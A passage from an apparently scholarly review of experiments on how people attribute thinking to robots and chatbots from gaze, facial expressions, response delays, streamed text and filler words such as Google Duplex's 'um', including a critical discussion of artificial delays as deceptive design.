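A robot can pass the test in this way even if the judgements carry a little information. If, for example, participants said "person" in 60% of the human-controlled rounds and 50% of the programmed ones, the likelihood ratio of that answer would be 1.2. An observer who started at even odds could then raise the probability of human control to about 55% after hearing "person".

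This question is better than a rating scale because it has a right answer, but it is a different question from whether iCub thinks. The participants knew that another person might really be pressing the buttons, so those who answered "person" were guessing who controlled the robot and did not have to credit it with a mind. The Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour* presents the result as evidence that response timing can make a robot seem human. For voice agents, the more worrying implication is that a designer can easily vary response latency at random, regardless of how hard the question is, and listeners may mistake that variation for hesitation or readiness.

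### Eye contact that slows a decision

Belkaid and colleagues (2021) tested whether a robot's gaze affects people's decisions as they make them. Forty people played against iCub in a strategic game based on chicken, in which two simulated cars drove towards each other and each player chose whether to go straight on or give way. Before every choice, the participants had to look at the robot, which either met their eyes or looked away. The researchers recorded the participants' choices, response times and electrical brain activity.

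*When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, from the Italian Institute of Technology, reports that people took longer to decide when iCub met their eyes. The robot's gaze also affected the synchronisation of their brain activity, their strategies, their sensitivity to the outcomes of earlier rounds and their decision threshold. In the usual mathematical model of fast choices, a person accumulates noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold. With a higher threshold, the person needs more evidence and takes longer. If gaze changes the threshold, it affects how readily people commit to a choice and doesn't only delay the button press.

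The same robot sat opposite participants in both conditions, so the difference came from whether it looked at them, not from its presence. In a game like chicken, people have a reason to process the other player's gaze because it might help them predict what that player will do. But the researchers controlled iCub's gaze as an experimental condition, so it was a poor guide to the robot's next move.

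Eye contact can attract attention automatically, and dealing with it takes time, so the slower decisions do not show that participants believed iCub was watching them and forming a plan. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* reviews earlier iCub work, including brain recordings that suggest people filter out irrelevant information less well after eye contact with the robot. The study itself found that the robot's gaze affected how people dealt with conflicting information, but not how they adjusted to it from one trial to the next. Attention explains both results well enough without assuming that participants believed the robot had a mind.

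*Psychophysiological responses* tested the connection more directly by recording people's brain, muscle, skin and heart responses as a humanoid robot looked at them or away from them, and by varying how intentional the robot seemed. The N170, a brain response that occurs about 170 milliseconds after a face appears, was larger when the robot looked straight at people, and so was activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling. Neither effect depended on how intentional the robot seemed. A brain recording can therefore show that someone has registered a robot's gaze as a social signal without showing whether they think the robot has a mind.

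iCub's gaze can still change how people treat it, whatever they believe about the robot. The review of iCub work also covers a task by Schellen and colleagues in which people could give the robot honest or deceptive feedback. They deceived it less often after trials in which it had responded to their choice with eye contact. A company that wanted franker answers from its customers could use the same effect. However, most of the iCub experiments measured small changes over short laboratory sessions, and we can't infer from slower choices in a car game or fewer lies to a robot how people would act on its advice.

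The Italian Institute of Technology infers from the delayed decisions that a robot's social signals could distract people who need to concentrate, as in a factory or an air traffic control room. It says such signals might help a robot assist with childcare, the care of older people or autism therapy.

### Gaze in robots that run language models

In these experiments, Nao and iCub mostly worked from prepared answers or fixed programs. Newer robots generate replies with a language model, so designers could make them look away when a real computation is taking place. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a Furhat robot, a talking head with a projected face, that looks away diagonally when it starts to generate a response.

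A language model does not by itself make a robot's gaze informative. In *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026), people played a word association game based on Codenames with a Nao that used GPT-4o-mini to converse. Each person played with two versions of the robot, in random order. One looked mostly at the person's face, with occasional glances at the board, and the other did the reverse. Neither stared at the person for more than five seconds at a time.

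A human partner who keeps looking at the board is probably studying the words on it. This Nao got its information about the game from a human game master, who entered each move by hand, and a script then updated the language model's instructions. The model generated the conversation, but the experimental condition determined where the robot mostly looked, so players had no reason to take a longer gaze at the board as a sign that the robot was thinking more about the words.

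## The thinking face of the android Nikola

The thinking face includes a frown and narrowed eyes as well as looking away. To frown and narrow its eyes, a robot needs brows and eyelids that move under something like skin, and few robots have them. Nikola, an android head built at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, has both. It looks like a boy, weighs about 4.6 kilograms and has 35 air-driven actuators, 29 of which move its silicone face.

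Researchers describe facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides them into numbered visible movements called action units. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 7 tightens the eyelids and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. Coders grade the strength of each unit from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). For *An Android for Emotional Interaction* (Sato, Namba and colleagues, 2022), a certified coder graded Nikola's facial movements. Its brow lowering reached C and its eyelid tightening D, but the mouth movement needed for a smile reached only A.

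In *How an Android Expresses “Now Loading…”*, Namba, Sato and colleagues (2024) studied which facial movements people make while thinking and whether the same movements would make Nikola look as if it was thinking.

### Five patterns from forty people

In Study 1, 40 Japanese adults aged 20 to 30 answered questions from a synthetic voice while being filmed. In the control task, participants silently counted for two seconds. The other five questions required thought and were about technology's effect on politics, life after the pandemic, 9 times 12, how to deal with an android that looks completely human, and what to do with 100 million yen. On average, people took 3.0 seconds to answer the multiplication question and 12.3 seconds to answer the politics question.

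Software scored 17 action units and the direction of gaze in every video frame. Many of these movements occur together, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few recurring combinations:

V ≈ W × H

Each row of V holds the measurements from one frame, each row of H describes a facial pattern, and W gives the amount of each pattern in each frame. None of the numbers can be negative, so patterns can be added but not subtracted. For example, a frame can combine a lot of frown with a little smile.

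The method found five patterns:

- a raised chin and inner brows, with tightened lips and a downward gaze
- an open mouth
- blinking
- lowered brows with narrowed eyes
- a smile with raised cheeks

All five facial patterns were stronger on average when people were thinking than when they were counting. The open mouth showed the clearest difference, but the researchers gave Nikola lowered brows and narrowed eyes, which they call the furrowed face. They worried that an open mouth might look deliberate and that the chin pattern might partly be measurement noise. The furrow had also appeared in earlier studies, when people posed a thinking expression and when observers judged which faces showed concentration. This choice makes sense for a robot, but it favours a face people already read as thoughtful over the movement that best separated thinking from counting.

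People do not reliably furrow their brows when they think. The paper's test statistic implies that roughly three in four participants furrowed more when thinking than when counting, if the differences between the two followed a bell curve. Only the politics and pandemic questions produced significantly more furrowing than counting did, so furrowing may be linked to long, open-ended questions more than to thinking in general. The results don't provide a likelihood ratio, because they give the average strength of the furrow, not how often it appeared.

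The study also can't settle whether the thinking face reveals a state of mind, as Darwin thought, or signals other people to wait, as Goodwin and Goodwin argued. Participants had a question to think about, but they also had an audience, because the researchers had asked them to treat the camera as a conversation partner.

### What viewers saw in the furrow

In Study 2, 89 online workers in Japan watched videos of Nikola responding to the politics and pandemic questions. Everyone saw three faces: a neutral one that did not move, a furrowed one, and a furrowed one with a smile. The researchers included the smile because people in Study 1 tended to smile and furrow at the same time.

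The furrowed face raised agreement with "This robot is thinking about the answer" by 2.14 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral face. It also raised ratings of genuineness by 1.28 points, appropriateness by 1.18 and human-likeness by 1.11, and lowered eeriness by 0.36. With the smile added, perceived thinking rose by only 1.01 points and eeriness increased by 0.81, while the other ratings did not change significantly. These poorer results may be partly due to the weakness of Nikola's smile.

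Some of the 2.14 points may be due only to the fact that the robot that furrowed its brow reacted at all. The neutral robot stayed completely still after someone asked it a question, and the study didn't include an unrelated movement, such as wrinkling the nose, for comparison.

Participants also described in their own words what psychological state the robot seemed to be in. The researchers sorted the answers into 14 categories, and the counts for each face add up to 168:

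| Description | Neutral | Furrowed | Furrowed and smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking seriously | 16 | 34 | 4 |
| Responding to a difficult question | 25 | 25 | 18 |
| Unconcerned | 79 | 4 | 8 |
| Depressed | 6 | 43 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 6 | 41 | 19 |
| Positive | 3 | 2 | 33 |
| Scornful or planning mischief | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Everything else | 33 | 19 | 35 |

Exactly half of the descriptions of the furrowed face were of a depressed or aggressive robot, and only a fifth were of serious thinking. If responding to a difficult question also counts as thinking, the total is 59 for the furrowed face and 41 for the neutral one, which is a much less striking difference than in the ratings.

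Participants gave the smiling face higher ratings for thinking than the neutral face, but when they described the faces in their own words, they mentioned thinking or a difficult question about half as often for the smiling face (22 times against 41). People may agree that a robot is thinking when a rating scale mentions thinking, even if the idea would not otherwise have occurred to them.

Many viewers saw aggression in the thinking face, which is not surprising because Nikola's anger face includes both of its movements, units 4 and 7. The anger face also uses unit 5, which raises the upper eyelids, and unit 23, which tightens the lips. But Sato and colleagues list unit 23 among the movements that Nikola's silicone skin could not produce, so the two faces differ in little more than the position of the upper eyelids.

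Human brows are just as ambiguous. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists anger, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain and physical effort among the states that go with lowered brows. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* notes that the frowning muscle responds to mental demands, but researchers also use it to measure negative feelings. Thinking can also be mistaken for emotion. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), faces classed as "Sad" or "Disgust" often belonged to people who were concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer.

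When it doesn't follow a question, Nikola's furrowed brow can look like disagreement. In *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, Diel, Sato and colleagues (2025) showed one-second clips of Nikola to 120 Japanese and 120 German adults, who rated each clip on 22 scales. The researchers call the combination of units 4 and 7 a "not-face" or "thinking face", and described it to the raters as "Negation or disagreement". The Germans rated that description highest, while the Japanese rated suspicion significantly higher. The Dutch viewers who expected a refusal from a frowning animated woman had read lowered brows in much the same way.

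### A face compared with a row of dots

Study 3 compared Nikola's face with the familiar dots that show a chatbot is busy. Forty Japanese students watched videos in which someone asked for a good sushi restaurant in Tokyo or asked about technology's effect on Japanese politics. After 2.5 seconds, Nikola or a chatbot replied "Of course." During the wait, Nikola either furrowed its brow or kept a neutral face, and the chatbot showed either a growing row of dots or nothing.

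Across the two agents, the thinking displays increased the impression that the agent was thinking (F(1,39) = 5.92, p = .02). The increase was larger for the dots than for the furrow, but the difference was not significant (p = .065). The study gives no support to the idea that a machine needs a face to seem thoughtful.

The effect of Nikola's face may have been weaker than the paper suggests. According to the paper, two follow-up tests showed that Nikola and the chatbot did not differ in perceived thinking with neutral displays (F = 1.76, p = .19) but did with thinking displays (F = 7.26, p = .01). Those values are mathematically incompatible with the paper's overall difference between the agents (F = 27.54). They would fit the other results if each test had compared one agent's thinking and neutral displays, as the paper's follow-up tests for human-likeness do. If so, the chatbot's dots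 significantly increased perceived thinking, but Nikola's furrow on its own did not. The paper also gives the same F value, 136.99, for both eeriness and appropriateness, so a reporting error is plausible.

The furrow made Nikola seem more human-like, whereas the dots had only a marginal effect on the chatbot's human-likeness (p = .06). Hiroshima University, where Namba works, announced that a thinking face eases the "eerie discomfort" people feel with androids. That claim rests on the 0.36-point drop in eeriness in Study 2, which Study 3 did not reproduce.

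Namba and colleagues suggest that the dots did well because people already know them as a sign to wait. A student could therefore agree that the chatbot was "thinking" and mean only that an answer was on its way. But people can read more than that into a display without a face. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), users took a chatbot's visible thinking time as a sign of effort, and those using an emotionally supportive version felt it was pausing to think about them and their needs. Movement alone can also suggest a state of mind. When Bector and colleagues asked viewers to describe a robot arm's hesitant movement in their own words, the most common word was "confused".

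### Attribution with no thinking behind it

Neither agent in Study 3 had anything to work out. Nikola's expressions were scripted, and the reply "Of course" did not answer either question. The experiments involved no information processing behind the expressions, although the university's announcement describes robots that furrow their brows "while processing information". They measured only what viewers attributed to the robot, and a high rating for genuineness may mean only that the face was a good imitation.

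The participants also watched recordings of someone else asking a question, so they weren't waiting for an answer or making a decision themselves. Someone talking to Nikola might pay less attention to its brows or find the silence more irritating. All the participants in the three studies were Japanese, and Japanese and German raters differed in the later experiment, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

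Asking people directly about thinking is probably the most serious limitation, because they responded so differently when they chose their own words. A better experiment would test whether people wait longer for a robot that furrows its brow, as they did for the animated librarian who looked away, or whether they rely more on its answer. *Multivariate Timing and Granger Causality Analysis of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry* (2026) describes a set-up that films people's faces while they watch Nikola, to see whether they copy its expressions. This avoids leading questions, but people can copy a frown without believing that the robot is thinking.

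### Letting software choose the face

Newer systems choose expressions automatically, but often to convey emotion. In *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, Fujii, Ishi and colleagues (2025) had visitors to Expo 2025 in Osaka describe a situation to Nikola. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o inferred suitable emotions, and Nikola displayed one of 63 prepared expressions. The researchers analysed the ratings of 327 visitors whose conversations had run smoothly. Visitors who had not named a feeling or physical state rated the response as slightly more appropriate than those who had (3.69 against 3.54 out of 4).

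The researchers suggest that these visitors credited the robot with working out the emotion itself. The credit was partly deserved, because "when your lie is discovered" leaves more to infer than "when you are happy after winning the lottery". But visitors chose their own wording, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result was also only just significant on a one-sided test (p = .047).

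In *Xpress* (2025), a language model selects an emotion for each reply, and the robot shows the matching face for the first three seconds of its speech. *ARIG* (2025), which generates moving heads for avatars, comes closer to a thinking face. It predicts the avatar's conversational state, and one state is "pause to think", in which the avatar may look thoughtful with its eyes to one side. The software uses signals such as voice activity to predict when a thoughtful look would suit the conversation, which doesn't require checking whether the program writing the reply is still working on it.

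*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot's facial expressions with signals from inside a language model. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers score each hidden state from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited, using directions they derived from emotionally rated words, and the robot's face moves to match. The face first moves after 0.96 seconds, compared with about 10 to 26 seconds for earlier methods that label a finished reply.

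The expression in Emo-H2A is a state-linked cue that reflects the emotional tone of the reply. The system blends seven expressions, including neutral and anger, and none of them represents thinking. If the robot frowns, the wording may be angry or sad, but the frown doesn't indicate how much computation went into the reply.

An android head called Kim shows a thinking face while it processes a question. In *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026) put Kim in a tourist office, a building authority and a library in Stuttgart. They cite the Nikola studies in support of the thinking animation, which starts when the visitor switches off the microphone and so is linked to a real event in the system. Ten of the 49 visitors who filled in a questionnaire still mentioned the slow replies. All 49 used a version with the animation, so the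 study cannot show whether it made the wait easier.

Only part of the processing time goes to working out an answer. Kim also has to transcribe the question, turn the answer into speech and animate its lips. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) describes an earlier android with similar software. The median wait was 5.43 seconds, more than twice as long as in Study 3, and the slowest step was animating the mouth, which took 2.65 seconds on average. The answer was already written by then, so a thinking face shown during that step would wrongly suggest that the robot was still deciding what to say.

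## A chatbot with artificial delays

Kim's visitors waited in front of a face, which can look thoughtful, sad or broken. A text chatbot has no brows, gaze or voice, so if people still infer thought when it pauses, the pause alone is enough to suggest thought. A text experiment can also change the length of the pause and keep everything else the same.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested artificial delays with 240 American adults and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. After every message, the software showed only a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of the reply, then released the text at 25 tokens a second. Each participant's delay stayed the same throughout. About half the participants did creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving an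 email to a friend who wanted to leave a marketing job and become an artist. After three tasks, participants rated the chatbot's responses on seven scales from 1 to 7.

The software sent each request to GPT-4o immediately and stored the incoming text until the delay was over. The model was therefore writing during part of the wait, but the experimenters had fixed the length of the wait, which did not affect the answer. The pause was a scripted cue with a likelihood ratio of 1, because it was equally long before easy and hard replies.

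People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 among those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 among those who waited 20. Ratings for usefulness were also higher at 9 seconds than at 2 (6.44 against 6.19). The delay made no significant difference to the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust, or to how demanding people found the work.

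The length of the delay also did not significantly change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied and pasted. The type of task mattered more. People sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks.

### A small effect and 63 missing people

Thoughtfulness ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher with a 9-second delay than with a 2-second delay. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than a random person from the 2-second group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the delay made no difference.

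The evidence for this difference is only moderate. Tan and colleagues used a rank-based test, which suits ratings that bunch near the top of a scale, and found that both longer delays differed significantly from the 2-second delay (p = .008 and p = .040). An ordinary comparison of averages, with the usual correction for three groups, would put both differences just short of significance. The result for usefulness would not be significant after correcting for the seven ratings tested.

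The researchers also excluded 63 of the 309 people with valid logs because their median delay was more than 20% over the target. The rule allowed an overrun of 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so a slow connection or a busy server was much more likely to disqualify someone with the short delay. The researchers do not report how many people they excluded from each group. If most came from the 2-second group, the people left in it may have had better connections or typed different requests, and random assignment would no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

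The exclusions could have exaggerated the effect or hidden some of it. The final groups were almost equal, at 79, 80 and 81 people, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers may have replaced the excluded people with new recruits. An analysis that kept everyone in their original group would show how much the exclusions mattered.

About 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. The researchers asked the 140 people who said they had noticed one how it had affected them. Forty-three (31%) described the chatbot as thinking or processing, and 63 (45%) reported little or no impact. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, including one person in the 20-second group who wondered whether the internet had cut out.

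The 43 people make up 18% of the sample, and the question may have prompted their answers, because it listed thoughtfulness among the qualities that a delay might affect. "Processing" is also a fair description of what a computer does. One participant assumed that a long answer "was taking a little time to generate", which is a reasonable assumption about software but was mostly wrong here, because the experimenters had chosen the 20-second delay.

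For the thoughtfulness rating, participants judged whether the responses "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account", and someone could agree simply because the advice was good. The delay may therefore have improved their opinion of the answer without making them believe that the chatbot had deliberated. It may also have given them time to reread the task and get more out of the reply, although only five people, all in the 9-second group, said they had used the wait productively.

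### Effort and the display of effort

Tan and colleagues explain their result by the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by how much effort something seems to have taken. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the 2004 experiments by Kruger and others behind the term, in which people rated a poem or a painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. The heuristic is reasonable when people can't judge the work itself, but it leads chatbot users to treat a long wait as evidence of a better answer.

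A related effect, the "labor illusion", depends on showing the work. In experiments that Buell and Norton published in 2011, people used simulated travel and dating websites. According to Chen and colleagues, users who watched a display of the search while they waited valued the service more than users who got identical results at once. The amount of searching the site actually did made no difference. When Buell and Norton showed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with the display than without it at every wait length, but their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

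The labor illusion doesn't fit the chatbot experiment well, because a pulsing cursor shows hardly any work. The effort heuristic fits better, but it doesn't explain why participants gave the chatbot almost no more credit after a 20-second delay than after a 9-second one. Impatience may have cancelled some of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues found that the way answers were displayed had a much larger effect outside the laboratory. They studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, if a model had recently answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer or reused the stored one. Fresh answers appeared as the model wrote them, over a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored answers appeared in a median of 0.3 seconds.

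For 265 texts, visitors picked a winner both when the text was new and appeared gradually and when the site reused it and showed it all at once. The texts won 57% of these votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Visitors also called the instant version less complete and more superficial, and more often called it incorrect. These votes count as behaviour because the site collects them to compare models and the visitors chose their own questions.

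Longer waits brought no such advantage. On busy days for the companies running the models, answers slowed for reasons unrelated to the question. Chen and colleagues used this variation to estimate that doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between -5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Doubling the wait also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Slowness had a similar negative effect across 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from everyday use.

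This is compatible with the laboratory result, because busy servers slow the whole answer, whereas Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word. But the finding makes it hard to defend a general rule that slower answers seem better. The penalty for instant answers may not come from beliefs about effort, since text that appears gradually may be easier to follow than a sudden block.

### When slowness counts against a machine

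Slowness can also make an algorithm seem worse. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. People judged an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and were less willing to rely on them, when the algorithm responded slowly. When a human made the prediction, slowness made it seem more accurate.

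Participants saw slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they did not give the algorithm credit for it. They thought prediction was easy for an algorithm, so a slow one seemed to be struggling. People judge each other the same way when a task is easy. Someone who takes ten seconds to add 7 and 5 seems to be struggling rather than being careful.

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, seem to have found the reverse, though "improves" could mean that users' assessments became more favourable or more accurate. Tan and colleagues cite the paper both as evidence that slow advice can seem more trustworthy and as evidence that delays help people tell good advice from bad. If the assessments became more accurate, the result does not conflict with Efendić and colleagues' finding, since a person with time to think may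 well decide that the algorithm is wrong. Park and colleagues motivate their study with high-stakes decisions such as parole, where more accurate assessments would be an advantage.

Expected difficulty may explain why slowness hurt the predictions but not the chatbot's answers. Writing a tactful email looks hard, even for a computer, so people may think the pause is necessary. If so, a delay should help when the question is hard and hurt when it is easy. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference between creation and advice tasks in how delay affected thoughtfulness, but both kinds of task were open-ended. A better test would compare the effect of the same nine-second delay on answers to a simple sum and a career dilemma.

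The studies also measured different things, so their findings may be compatible. Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy and reliance, while the chatbot's delay affected ratings of thoughtfulness and usefulness but not trust. A reader can find an answer more thoughtful without thinking it more likely to be true.

Experience with AI assistants may also affect how people interpret delays. Companies now offer fast modes alongside slower ones that reason for longer, so regular users have good reason to expect the slow mode to do more computation. All participants in the delay experiment used AI assistants at least once a month, and some may have applied the same expectation to a single model whose delay did not reflect extra computation. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier chatbot experiment by Gnewuch and others in which delays affected novices and experienced users differently.

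### Typing animations and "thinking" labels

Most chatbots show their answers a few words at a time, as if someone were typing. Kereopa-Yorke (2025), in *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability*, calls this a simulation of reflection and claims that the software has generated the whole answer before the animation begins.

This is wrong as a general description. A language model uses the tokens it has already written to choose the next one, and a chatbot that streams its answer displays the tokens as the model produces them, so the last sentence usually does not exist yet when the user reads the first. Kereopa-Yorke bases the claim on a visual analysis of chat interfaces, which cannot show when the server finished writing.

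The claim is true of some chatbots, however. The programmers of compar:IA wrote code to release stored answers in about fifteen pieces, with short pauses "to mimic real streaming behavior". The pauses were much shorter than intended because of the way the server read the two answers together, so the stored answers appeared almost at once. If the code had worked, visitors would have seen a finished answer appear as if it were being generated live.

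The chatbot in the delay experiment probably also finished its answers before displaying them. If GPT-4o wrote 50 tokens a second, it would have finished a 400-token answer after 8 seconds. Someone in the 20-second group would have waited another 12 seconds and then watched the finished text appear over a further 16.

Even when a chatbot shows text as the model generates it, a reader can tell little about how hard the question was. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether it is writing a greeting or a proof. The speed of the text depends mostly on the size of the model, the hardware and the number of other users.

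Reasoning models do use waiting time to work on the answer. They first generate intermediate text, which can change the answer, so the extra computation counts as deliberation. A "thinking" label that appears only while the model is generating this text is a state-linked cue, whether or not the text accurately describes the computation behind the answer. Choosing a reasoning mode changes the computation, while a typing animation changes only the display, but Kereopa-Yorke groups ChatGPT's "Reason" function and Grok's "Think" mode with typing animations as ways of simulating reflection.

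A label that appears as soon as the user presses "send" is less informative, because it also covers time spent waiting for a free server. On compar:IA's busy days, answers took longer but contained less reasoning text, so a visitor who took the longer wait as a sign of extra thought would have been wrong.

Users can't see what triggers a label, but labels affect how they feel about the system. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing the words "Analyzing your request…" during a pause increased trust and made the chatbot seem more transparent. In *Watching AI Think*, the thinking displays of a chatbot designed to sound expert led people to say they trusted its suggestions more and were more willing to accept them.

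### Should designers add delays?

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools "might deliberately pace responses", even when the model could answer sooner, and match the pace to the type of task. One reason is "positive friction", a small slowdown that gives users time to reflect. A learning tool might use a pause to ask students what they expect the answer to include. This would work even if the students knew the pause was artificial.

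The other reason to add a delay is that very fast replies can seem shallow. Such a delay works only if users take it as a sign of quality. Tan says in NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* that a short pause "can signal care and deliberation", but the seconds added in the experiment involved neither, so the sign would be false.

The researchers warn that novices may trust slow answers too much and that even short artificial waits could be risky in healthcare or finance. If designers adjust timing to influence how users see an answer, the researchers want them to explain this to users or let users control the timing. Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

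Tan and colleagues call the deceptive version "performative deliberation", in which hesitation, slow pacing or a staged release of text simulates mental effort and leads users to credit the system with more reasoning or competence than it has. They attribute the idea to *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a 2025 taxonomy of manipulative chatbot behaviour by Shi, Xiao and colleagues. But the paper's main text does not contain the phrase, and none of its eleven categories concerns timing. The closest are needlessly long replies and opaque reasoning, which includes inventing references to look authoritative. The taxonomy therefore provides no evidence about delays, and the term seems to come from Tan and colleagues themselves.

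Shi and colleagues tested whether people notice manipulation in text. They showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies and asked whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive. Fifteen people did not object to the needlessly long reply, even with a concise one beside it. Performative deliberation may be harder to spot, because the reply contains nothing to object to and users rarely see the same answer without the delay. Almost a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds for every reply did not report noticing any delay.

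The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) argues in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”* that artificial delays are an unethical trick, and that researchers who discover a false belief about AI should correct it instead of helping designers exploit it. Software has long used fake progress bars, but Elgan thinks chatbots are different because many people already believe chatbots think or feel.

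Elgan overstates the advice in saying the researchers want delays before answers to moral dilemmas, which their paper does not mention. But the objection does apply to slowing a writing assistant so that its answers seem less shallow. Elgan would prefer answers as fast as possible, but also suggests that random delays might teach people that a pause does not mean thought. Random delays would indeed be unrelated to a question's difficulty, but they could also make a chatbot seem more human, as varied response times did for iCub.

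The commercial case for delays is weak too. Given the votes and the lost follow-up questions, Chen and colleagues conclude that their results do not support adding delays to make answers seem more thoughtful. Releasing stored answers at reading speed is harder to judge, because it might make them easier to follow or only make people think better of them.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether the advantage of gradual text depends on a mistaken belief about the model's effort. Half the readers would be told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Both groups would see the same answers with the same timing, either gradually or mostly in a final burst. If gradual text kept its advantage among informed readers, designers could use it openly. If the advantage shrank, the mistaken belief would account for at least part of it, and designers could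 keep all of it only by leaving readers uninformed.

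## Hesitations and filler words in voice agents and avatars

The chatbot's users could see a pulsing cursor, but on the telephone a few seconds of silence can mean that the other side is thinking, the line has dropped or nobody heard the question. Designers of voice agents therefore often add a filler, which is a word, sound or gesture that occupies the silence before an answer, such as "um", "let me see" or a hand on the chin.

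The best-known example is Google Duplex, a system demonstrated by Google in May 2018 that phoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for people. In a call to a salon quoted by Quartz, Duplex said "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd", asked for a time "between 10am and, uh, 12pm", and filled gaps in the conversation with "Mm-hmm".

### Why Duplex said "um"

Duplex produced part of its speech by joining short units of sound, and it added a "hmm" or an "uh" to cover the joins where neighbouring units differed widely. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explain that it also added these sounds during waits to signal that it was still processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts. They report that conversations with these hesitations seemed more familiar and natural in user studies, but give no figures.

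Other hesitations came from the need for speed. People expect an immediate answer to a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster but less reliable models. In extreme cases it used a quicker approximation instead of waiting for its main neural network. It could then respond in under 100 milliseconds, usually with a more hesitant reply. At other times, such as before Duplex answered a very complex sentence, Google added a delay to make the conversation feel more natural.

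When Duplex hesitated while using the quick approximation, it had done less to understand the other person, much as the quiz speakers who said "um" were less sure of their answers. A receptionist would have been right to take the hesitation as a sign of uncertainty, but not as a sign of careful thought, because the hesitant replies came from less computation.

Duplex's pause before answering a complex sentence worked more like the scripted "hmm" of the hypothetical hospital robot. An "uh" that covered a join between two sound units reflected only those units. These hesitations could sound alike on the telephone, so even a receptionist who knew how Duplex worked could have learned little from a single "um".

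### A caller that passed as human

The public argument about Google's Duplex was about deception. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex talking to people who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. Fortune (2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called it "horrifying" that Google had added "'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end".

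Leviathan and Matias describe a different motive, to let people speak normally instead of adapting to a stilted machine. Both descriptions can be accurate. The sounds made Duplex comfortable to talk to but also harder to recognise as software, and a designer can cause the second effect while intending only the first.

Google soon promised that Duplex would identify itself. The Irish News' *Google’s AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018) quotes a spokesman who said that the company was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" and had stressed transparency from the beginning. The engineers' original announcement did call transparency important, but its example was making the intent of the call clear, which can be done without revealing that the caller is a program. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone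 Calls*, Google was asked how the disclosure would work and did not explain. Google then began testing Duplex with real businesses on a small scale, Scientific American reported.

Disclosing that a speaker is a machine addresses the complaint that people did not know what they were talking to. But people who know this may still interpret its hesitations, such as "um", as they would a person's.

### Remembering a refusal

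When someone answers a party invitation with "um, I'll tell you later", the host may conclude that they are not coming. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether people also interpret a robot's hesitation as rejection. In their first experiment, 63 participants watched videos of a humanoid robot replying to a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations, and then took a memory test on the conversations. Participants were significantly more likely to interpret the robot's replies as rejections when it hesitated than when it replied fluently.

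In the second experiment, another 59 people listened to the same conversations, presented as exchanges between two humans. Hesitation again biased them towards remembering a rejection, and a combined analysis found no difference in the size of the bias between the two experiments.

The finding does not establish that the two biases are equal. With about 60 people in each group, a comparison like this would reliably detect only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more. Besides having different speakers, the experiments differed in format, since the first group watched videos and the second only listened. But the robot's hesitations clearly had an effect, even though people knew the speaker was a robot.

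A memory test suits this purpose better than a rating because it can detect an inference that participants would not report if asked about the robot. But the inference is about what the robot meant by its reply, not how long it had thought. People could apply a habit of conversation ("um" before a vague answer usually means no) without imagining anything happening inside the robot.

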